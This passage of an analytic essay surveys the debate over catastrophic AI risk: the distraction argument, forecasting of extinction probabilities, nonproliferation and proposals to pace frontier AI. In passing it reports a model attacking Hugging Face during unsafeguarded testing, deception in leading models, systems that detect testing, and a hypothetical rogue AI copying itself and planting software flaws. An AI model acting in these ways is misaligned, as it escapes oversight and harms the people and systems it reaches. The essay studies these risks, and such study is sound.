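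Some of these proposals would appeal to people who fear superintelligence. Whittaker pointed out that her limits on data collection would deprive companies of what they need to train ever more powerful models. A ban on autonomous weapons would keep such weapons away from an AI system that had escaped control.

The claim returned in 2026 after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, AI-generated child abuse imagery, copyright violation and political deepfakes. He also thinks that stories of doom mislead people about who is responsible for harm. Many news reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face. Ball prefers the explanation of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI was testing the model without its usual safeguards against hacking and engineers had accidentally left it a route to the internet. If the public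 hears a story about an uncontrollable machine, it may not ask why the company's security was so poor. This charge is more specific than the complaint that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms, and it could be true even if AI safety were getting more news coverage than ever.

In Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall objects that arguments about extinction get stuck on details, such as how a language model could make a deadly pathogen without laboratory staff. He wants oversight that covers disasters short of extinction. One of his examples, from a reader, is a war with AI systems on both sides that humanity might well win, though the survivors might not be glad of it. That is at least as speculative as many of the scenarios other critics dismiss. Marshall objects to the arguments about extinction in particular, so his complaint gives little support to setting aside all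 long-range risks.

### How attention could run out

A warning about one danger doesn't obviously make people neglect another. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest explanation of why it might. Three of its four authors are academics and the other is a vice president at Google. The essay argues that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, that researchers can't consider every risk at once, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The premises below set out the argument, with the unstated steps filled in.

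1. Legislators, researchers, funders and reporters can deal with only a few problems at a time.
2. They copy one another's choice of problem, so a subject that alarms some of them soon occupies many.
3. Extinction would be so terrible that warnings about it attract more attention than its probability justifies.
4. At least some of that attention would otherwise have gone to near-term harms from AI.
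5. Without that attention, nobody passes or enforces the rules that would reduce those harms.
6. Therefore, warnings of extinction leave near-term harms worse than they would otherwise be.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, and the fifth is roughly true of most legislation. The fourth is the weakest. Richards and colleagues themselves say that a focus on extinction would probably also distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. But if a minister spends an hour less on migration policy, that hour isn't taken from work on biased software. They also grant that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, which could increase the total attention that AI receives.

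Suppose a legislature devotes 100 hours a year to AI, all of it to near-term harms. Warnings of extinction then lead it to devote more time to AI, but half of the new total goes to extinction. If the total rises to 300 hours, near-term harms get 150, more than before. If it rises only to 150, they get 75. Attention is finite in both cases, so that limit alone doesn't determine whether near-term harms gain or lose time, because the result depends on how much the total grows.

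BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes another mechanism, in which misinformation and threats to privacy look trivial beside the end of humanity, so people may stop caring about them even if they have plenty of time to think about both. Hoes and Gilardi looked for an effect of this kind in survey experiments.

The third premise depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues think it very unlikely, partly because an AI system would need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres until the whole economy ran without them. They also expect people to have many chances to notice the danger and step in. They compare extinction by AI to a large asteroid strike, on which the world spends relatively little because it is improbable. Swoboda and colleagues reply that these safeguards may not work against a superintelligence, since a system far better than people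 at planning and persuasion could probably get what it needs without their informed consent. If Richards and colleagues are wrong about the probability, the risk may deserve the attention, even if this takes attention away from something else.

Richards and colleagues also say that giving priority to existential risk can impair work on known harms, but that the reverse isn't true. Since an hour spent on biased lending is also an hour not spent on loss of control, this follows only if work on near-term harms reduces the risk of extinction too. They argue that it often does, and that training people to resist AI-aided scams, for example, is the obvious defence against a manipulative superintelligence. This is plausible, but Swoboda and colleagues point out, in reply to a similar argument, that someone may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which present weaknesses matter most.

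The essay's conclusion is milder than its title. Richards and colleagues support continuing some research on existential risk, and deny only that the risk deserves to be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They want rules that prevent inappropriate uses of AI and make its development more transparent. They worry that limits on releasing open models, which might help contain a rogue AI, could hinder transparency and protect monopolies.

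### Whether the evidence supports the argument

Swoboda and colleagues, mostly philosophers, assembled a version of the distraction argument from articles and interviews, then tested it. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who advocate self-regulation dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. Its second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

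| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Unclear; more money could support work on both |
| Executives dominate debate and advocate self-regulation | Partly; academics and civil society are also prominent | Probably not; executives already had money and power | It could, but warnings of extinction strengthen the case for binding rules |
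| Companies steer discussion to future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | California's record suggests not | Possibly, in principle |

They concluded that the claim was "largely unsupported". They noted that Governor Newsom signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing the bill on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cited Google searches and grants as evidence that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown.

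A legislature that did concentrate on future AI wouldn't necessarily be neglecting near-term harms. To show neglect, a critic would have to show that the legislature would otherwise have addressed those harms, rather than an unrelated matter such as roads. Some rules also serve both purposes. A law that makes developers of advanced models report security failures may help to contain a dangerous future system, but it also helps customers whose data has already leaked. Swoboda and colleagues therefore reject the second premise as well as most of the first.

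Their analysis makes it hard to claim confidently that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms, but it has weaknesses. Much of it points out that nobody has shown a causal link, which doesn't show that there is none. The evidence on what companies say is thin and relies partly on one remark by Google's chief executive, who called inaccurate and biased images from the company's AI "unacceptable". Newsom's veto is also an awkward example, because legislators had already spent time on the bill, and lost time is what the critics complain about. The four effects don't include the Noema essay's mechanism of limited, imitative attention, and the paper's only response to it is the general point that attention isn't always zero-sum. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, has an interest in the result because he works at the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 letter that called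 for a pause.

They also concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator worried about bias might start by making developers remove prejudiced and abusive material from their training data, but one worried about an AI takeover might think this achieves nothing. If there is money for only one programme, they can't both get the one they want.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the *Nature* editorial ignored a basic rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His first reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), circulated in July 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the rule in its title.

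Many institutions already set the burden of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients, even though most turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss it. He thinks *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so certain and calls its dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

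Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

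A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, so even a risk that small would deserve some thought. Aviation risk can be measured per flight, but nobody has settled on an equivalent unit for AI, which could be each new model, each year of development or the arrival of superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to putting moral and political arguments into mathematical form at all, because apparent precision hides how little anyone knows about the future. The organization also argues that focusing on human survival looks neutral because almost everyone favours survival, but directs attention to imagined catastrophes.

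Richards and colleagues anticipated this kind of argument and likened it to Pascal's wager, which says that one should believe in God because the punishment for unbelief is infinite. By that reasoning, any chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, which could justify giving up family life for a monastery. Price answers that the objection applies to tiny probabilities, and that experts think an AI catastrophe is far more likely than that. His case therefore depends on trusting those experts, who disagree with one another and have no track record of extinctions to learn from. He could reply that the doubters have no such record either and need to be much surer. That reply seems right, at least as a reason to keep studying the risk.

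The distraction claim could be true even if Price is right. An emergency room that tests everyone with chest pain has fewer doctors free to set broken bones, though the testing may still be worth it. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends that the same community work on short-term and long-term risks together. That might reduce the conflict between the two, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the budget.

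### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics go further and say that companies promote catastrophe because it helps them. They propose several motives.

One motive AI companies may have for talking about catastrophe is marketing, since a product that could end the human race sounds powerful enough to be useful to a business. An essay in The Wire Science says that "doomsaying is great marketing", and Bender made a similar point to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Another motive is avoiding accountability. In AI Now Institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky*, the institute's director, Amba Kak, says that talk of existential risk distracts from what really scares companies, which is regulation today. A third is regulatory capture. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* points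 out that OpenAI's rivals could copy ChatGPT, since almost everything involved in building it was public research. A company in that position might welcome rules that made copying harder.

A company can't easily use the same warning both to avoid regulation and to obtain rules strict enough to shut out its rivals. A critic who suspects a particular company of either motive should say which one, because the evidence for each would be different.

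Alexander answered all of these charges in October 2026, and his evidence on sincerity is good. He first points out that experts with no stake in the companies share the worry, and his survey figures come mostly from academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also became an activist. LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, isn't worried. Three people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is the opposite of what the theory about motives predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

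Alexander also shows that the warnings predate the companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei was already debating how to deal with the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He had no job in technology then, OpenAI did not exist, and Anthropic would not exist for about eight more years, so his warnings are unlikely to have begun as a plan to sell Claude. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which developers would neglect safety.

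Finally, Alexander says that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues offer a reason to agree, since they argue that frightening the public and legislators would probably bring more regulation. They add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be strange if the company wanted to spread fear. However, alarming the public is a bad strategy only if the resulting rules hurt the company that raised the alarm. A large company might benefit from an expensive licence even if it would have preferred no licence.

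Critics also argue that industry leaders' actions cast doubt on the sincerity of their warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Buolamwini likewise suggested that companies prove their commitment by not releasing the tools they claim to fear. Continuing to build such tools does look bad, but a company that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful rival. Its leaders can therefore sincerely fear the race and still take part in it, although this excuse is also very convenient for them.

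Alexander's reply leaves open whether the warnings benefit the companies even if they are sincere. Ball accepts that Coxon and others mean what they say, and he cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". In Prospect, Ball suggests that technology leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar view to Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who say the story of an imminent takeover diverts regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

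A sincere warning can also help a company commercially. Suppose an executive truly fears that terrorists will steal a model, and asks the government to require expensive security that her company already has. The rule may be good, but it will also burden her competitors. Legislators can't decide whether to pass it by judging her honesty. Amodei's record since 2013 is strong evidence that he believes what he says about catastrophe, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's draft bill covers the right harms.

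## The view that rules written for speculative scenarios aim at the wrong problems

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that warnings of AI catastrophe are "sincere but simply wrong" and make AI less safe. They complained that the public debate was limited to two other positions: that the danger is real and close, or that the people warning of it are insincere.

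Narayanan and Kapoor both want AI regulated. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a good example of how to deal with a dangerous new use of AI. They object to laws designed to contain a superintelligence, and think such laws could make more ordinary problems worse.

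In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how policies meant to reduce different AI risks can conflict. People who fear superintelligence will want a few closely watched organizations to control powerful AI, while people who fear terrorists, monopolies or authoritarian governments will want many people to have it, so that nobody dominates and defenders are as well equipped as attackers. A government can't fully do both, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work.

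Their case also depends on having time to correct mistakes. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organizations are slow to trust new tools with important work. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project, a research group that in 2025 expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly, it says, without their institutions' involvement.

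Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that an attacker can do harm without slow organizational change. Slow adoption therefore gives some reassurance about jobs but very little about cyberattacks.

### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call the asteroid YR4 a speculative risk, but not nuclear war, because the two are uncertain for different reasons. Early in 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, so the 2% reflected only the astronomers' ignorance, and further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, that number mostly reflects decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet, so more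 observation probably won't bring it to 0% or 100%.

Critics who hold this view put an AI system that turns on humanity in the same category as an asteroid strike, because the danger rests on assumptions that research might show to be false. They argue that the paperclip story assumes somebody would give enormous power to a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally. If such a robot were told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

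A more capable system might behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. Trying a system on small jobs first guards well against open failures but poorly against a system that can detect when it is being tested. This part of their argument therefore also depends on a forecast that methods of detection will keep up with deception.

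The AI Futures Project calls the whole category of speculative risks incoherent. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The Project adds that anyone who knew the whole future would give each event, nuclear war or AI catastrophe, a probability of either 0% or 100%.

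Disagreement about the size of the nuclear risk doesn't make the risk speculative. The weapons exist, a country has used them, and those forecasters can all agree that the risk is above zero. The point about foreknowledge is stronger, because it is hard to separate a fact nobody has discovered from an event that hasn't happened. Whether future AI systems will pursue their own goals depends partly on facts about computer science and partly on what people choose to build. The category's boundary is therefore unclear, but the category is still useful for asking what evidence would change someone's mind.

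The fact that a risk is speculative doesn't mean governments should give it a low priority. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 even though its true risk might be zero, and they had about seven years before the possible impact. Research that could settle a question is a reason to wait only if it will produce an answer before the harm could occur.

On this view, a risk can be extreme without being speculative. Narayanan has taught Princeton students that cascading failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for an extended period, and he considers the cause of this risk well understood. When Amodei said that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet, AI as Normal Technology called the wording somewhat exaggerated but said the possibility deserved study.

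### Where the probabilities come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor look for the evidence behind estimates of extinction by AI. They use the example of two computer scientists who announce an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without asking for their evidence.

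An insurer can defend its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no comparable history. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably suggest a very low risk, but only from current technology.

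Forecasters who lack past cases can sometimes use a model. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust a large impact would raise. The nearest equivalents for AI assume that a machine would need roughly as many computations as a human brain to match it. Even if that were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control the machine.

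The remaining option is the forecaster's own judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

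| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers can't use forecasters' track records to choose between these numbers when the event is very rare. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet the two would look almost identical on ordinary questions. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million predictions to show reliably which was better.

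That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough. No forecaster will answer that many either, so the conclusion still holds.

Later results from the tournament support it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) examines the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then and finds no significant correlation between people's accuracy on them and their views on existential risk.

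The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusted these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk, though underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't make those estimates wrong.

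Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have a better basis than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, his reply to them in Lawfare, he proposes to estimate the chance that people build AI more capable than themselves, the chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and the chance that it then wipes humanity out, and to multiply the three to get the overall risk. He finds precedents for each part, such as programs that beat people at chess, an AI system that "sorted" its data by deleting it, and the many species that humans have driven to extinction.

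Some made-up numbers show both the use and the weakness of this method.

| Forecaster | More capable AI is built | Its goals conflict with ours | It then causes extinction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.002% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |

Tokson's precedents don't rule out any of these rows, even though the pessimist's answer is more than 10,000 times the sceptic's. The method is useful for showing people where they disagree, but it doesn't bring their answers closer together.

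Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, reached a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. If nine of ten equally plausible models put the risk at 0.02% and the tenth puts it at 20%, the average is about 2%, a hundred times higher than nine of the estimates. A legislature that can't tell which model is right would still have to take that average seriously, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the 20% estimate is correct.

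Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should present a figure such as 10% as a measurement. Tokson also relies on a survey of AI experts. The survey is a reason to ask those experts what worries them, but their answers have to justify a law on their own merits.

Rough probability estimates still have some use. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, notes that the site's forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question was settled within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. The reply's better point is that they make forecasts too, including the claim that restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction. They give no probability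 for that claim, and it has no more of a reference class than the claims they reject.

### An unknown probability is not zero

The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of forgetting that if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, nobody knows that it is unlikely. It compares their reasoning to early opinion about COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" looked at how fast the virus was spreading and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because the world usually doesn't change very quickly.

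The comparison is partly fair. In early 2020 nobody could be sure that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. More observation could resolve that uncertainty, so the danger from this particular virus was arguably speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. By the time it did, it was too late for many governments to prepare.

However, the growthers could point to rising case counts and past pandemics, whereas AI takeover has no such record. The AI Futures Project admits that it chose a scare that came true and could have chosen the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The pandemic is good evidence that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but it isn't evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

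Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that the risk is zero or that governments should do nothing. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and says he is glad people are researching them. But the 2024 essay says policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, which is a stricter standard than it looks.

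Fire insurance would fail this standard, because the premium would be a waste of money if a family knew its house would never burn down. Families buy insurance because they don't know that. Any precaution whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail in the same way, however cheap it was. For such precautions, applying the standard has the same result as assuming that the probability of catastrophe is zero. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected in a comment that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful in that case too.

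A government can sometimes decide whether to adopt a rule without knowing exactly how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the rule would cut its probability, p, by a tenth. The rule's expected benefit is then p × $1 trillion. If the rule costs $10 million, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.001%. If it costs $1 billion, p has to be above 0.1%. If it costs $1 trillion, it would only break even if the catastrophe were certain. A government that knows only that p lies between 0.01% and 10% should accept the $10 million rule and reject the $1 trillion one, and it needs a better estimate only to decide on the $1 billion rule.

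This calculation doesn't help if the rule might increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe many restrictions might. The same problem affects the "maximin" strategy Tokson recommends, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. He supported California's SB 1047 as a small step in that direction. But if restrictions could leave hospitals without the AI tools they need to defend themselves against attack, both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted might end in catastrophe, and maximin wouldn't clearly favour either. Tokson also limits the strategy to "nontrivial" risks, so someone still has to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

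### Reasons that doubters can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", even when a calculation favours doing so. Funding research on cyber defence easily passes this test because it doesn't restrict anyone, whereas requiring a licence to build a model does. In their experience, many scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because the arguments for it convinced only people who already shared its assumptions.

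Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He is right if the principle is taken literally, since reasonable people dispute the beliefs behind many drug laws and environmental rules. It is harder to reject the milder principle that a government should be able to explain its restrictions to people who don't share the forecasters' outlook. Citing experts who put the risk at 10% doesn't meet that standard. But a doubter could accept a cheap safety test because specialists disagree and a mistake might be irreversible, without agreeing that superintelligence is likely.

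Narayanan and Kapoor's own milder version came in May 2026, in their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a better justification, the more it has these features:

- It restricts people because of harm that the government expects rather than harm that has occurred.
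- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

This scale is more useful than the original principle because it allows for degrees. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let the government block a model before it had hurt anyone, but Congress would have to pass the bill in the normal way. Whether the bill burdens the wrong people depends on the danger. A terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon bears most of the blame, but the developer is directly responsible if a model evades its control and attacks a hospital. So the argument from liberty is weaker against rules on loss of control than against rules on misuse, even though Narayanan and Kapoor consider loss of control more speculative.

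Etzioni's fear of panicked lawmaking is a different objection, because even calm, honest legislators can pass a law that they can't justify to doubters, and a law passed in fear can still be good. But his warning to Schlott that politicians would exploit public fear applies especially to speculative dangers, because voters can't check whether a law against such a danger has worked.

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, which now protects online banking, because it feared the software would help criminals. It later relaxed the rules. Both cases show that officials can start with rules that are too broad,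 and that legislatures and courts can correct them.

### Limiting who can have powerful AI

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's practical criticism is about nonproliferation. They use the term for export controls, licences to build powerful models, and bans on publishing a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

People who hold this view think limits on who can build or use powerful AI would be very hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are public, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and training runs will be harder for inspectors to spot as they need fewer computers. The supply of advanced chips limits who can train the newest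 models, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without repeating the training. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep powerful models out of public hands, a government would have to ban open models and restrict access to closed ones as well.

If nonproliferation did work, it would leave a few companies with more power over the market, and only their researchers could study the most capable models closely. It would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Similarly, a flaw in a model that thousands of products rely on could expose them all. A country that depended on keeping a model secret would be vulnerable if somebody stole it.

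Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences where attacks happen. A model can't detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for an advertisement or a fraud, but a spam filter can check incoming mail for suspicious patterns. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biosecurity as the most concrete of the catastrophic risks, so people on both sides of the debate could support such screening.

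The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls would help against early systems but doubts that they would stop a superintelligence. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from everyone except the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Intelligence agencies don't rely on computer security alone, and also try to make sure their staff aren't working for the enemy. The group thinks developers will similarly have to make sure an AI system doesn't want to harm people.

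Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, so their objection about concentrated power depends on their forecast that AI will remain a tool people can control. If that forecast is wrong, accepting concentrated power could be justified. The problem of enforcement doesn't depend on the forecast, because a ban that nobody can enforce won't contain a superintelligence either.

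Imperfect limits can still be useful for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor call American export controls on chips a modest intervention, and accept that voluntary evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Even a short delay might have helped in October 2026, when attackers rushed to exploit the flaws that AI tools had found in PHP. If a government holds back a model for three months and pays for hospitals and power companies to find and repair their weaknesses in that time, they will be safer when an equally capable open model appears, but the delay alone would leave them as exposed as before.

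## The view that extreme scenarios need attention before they are certain

Most people who want governments to act now on extreme AI scenarios accept that nobody can prove those scenarios will happen. They don't want to wait for proof, because a mistake might be permanent and the means of preventing one take years to build. This is a good reason to prepare, but less clearly a reason to slow AI down, which some of the same people had come to want by 2026.

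### From one sentence to an outline for a law

The extinction statement of May 2023 called reducing the risk "a global priority" in a single sentence, but did not say how governments should do it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that people could find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said in the release that it wasn't too early to set up institutions, and that governments should also deal with misinformation and malicious use.

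Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, were much more specific. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors, who include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, think that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too soon. These are their main requests:

- Regulators should make developers register frontier models and report incidents, and should give outside auditors full access from the start of development.
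- Developers should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with testable claims that a system's risks stay within limits set by the government. Aircraft and medical device makers already do this.
- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to halt it, and to require security that could keep out a foreign state's hackers.
- Public funders and large technology companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

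The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, has a much narrower aim. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They say competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They don't urge the government to slow AI development, although Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), says they do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately describes the request as one for the ability to brake if necessary. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a newsletter post strongly supporting the letter, points out that people could therefore sign without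 believing it was time to brake.

Amodei signed the letter, and in September he said that time had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says companies must improve their models more slowly but needn't stop training them. He wants governments to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access. He also wants governments to help companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and to seek coordination with authoritarian states while recognizing that compliance is hard to verify.

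By the end of November, Amodei had outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes another passage, in which Amodei says that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability.

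Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence. Casar responded to the new essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Regulators usually learn from accidents, which works only if people can still correct the mistake afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people might lose that ability. A system with goals its developers never intended could copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do, and plant flaws in the software it writes for banks and governments. Even without such a system, companies and armies might find AI faster and cheaper than staff, cut back on human checking because their rivals have done so, and end up depending on decisions that nobody can reverse. This is like Collingridge's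 worry about entrenched technology, but on a much larger scale.

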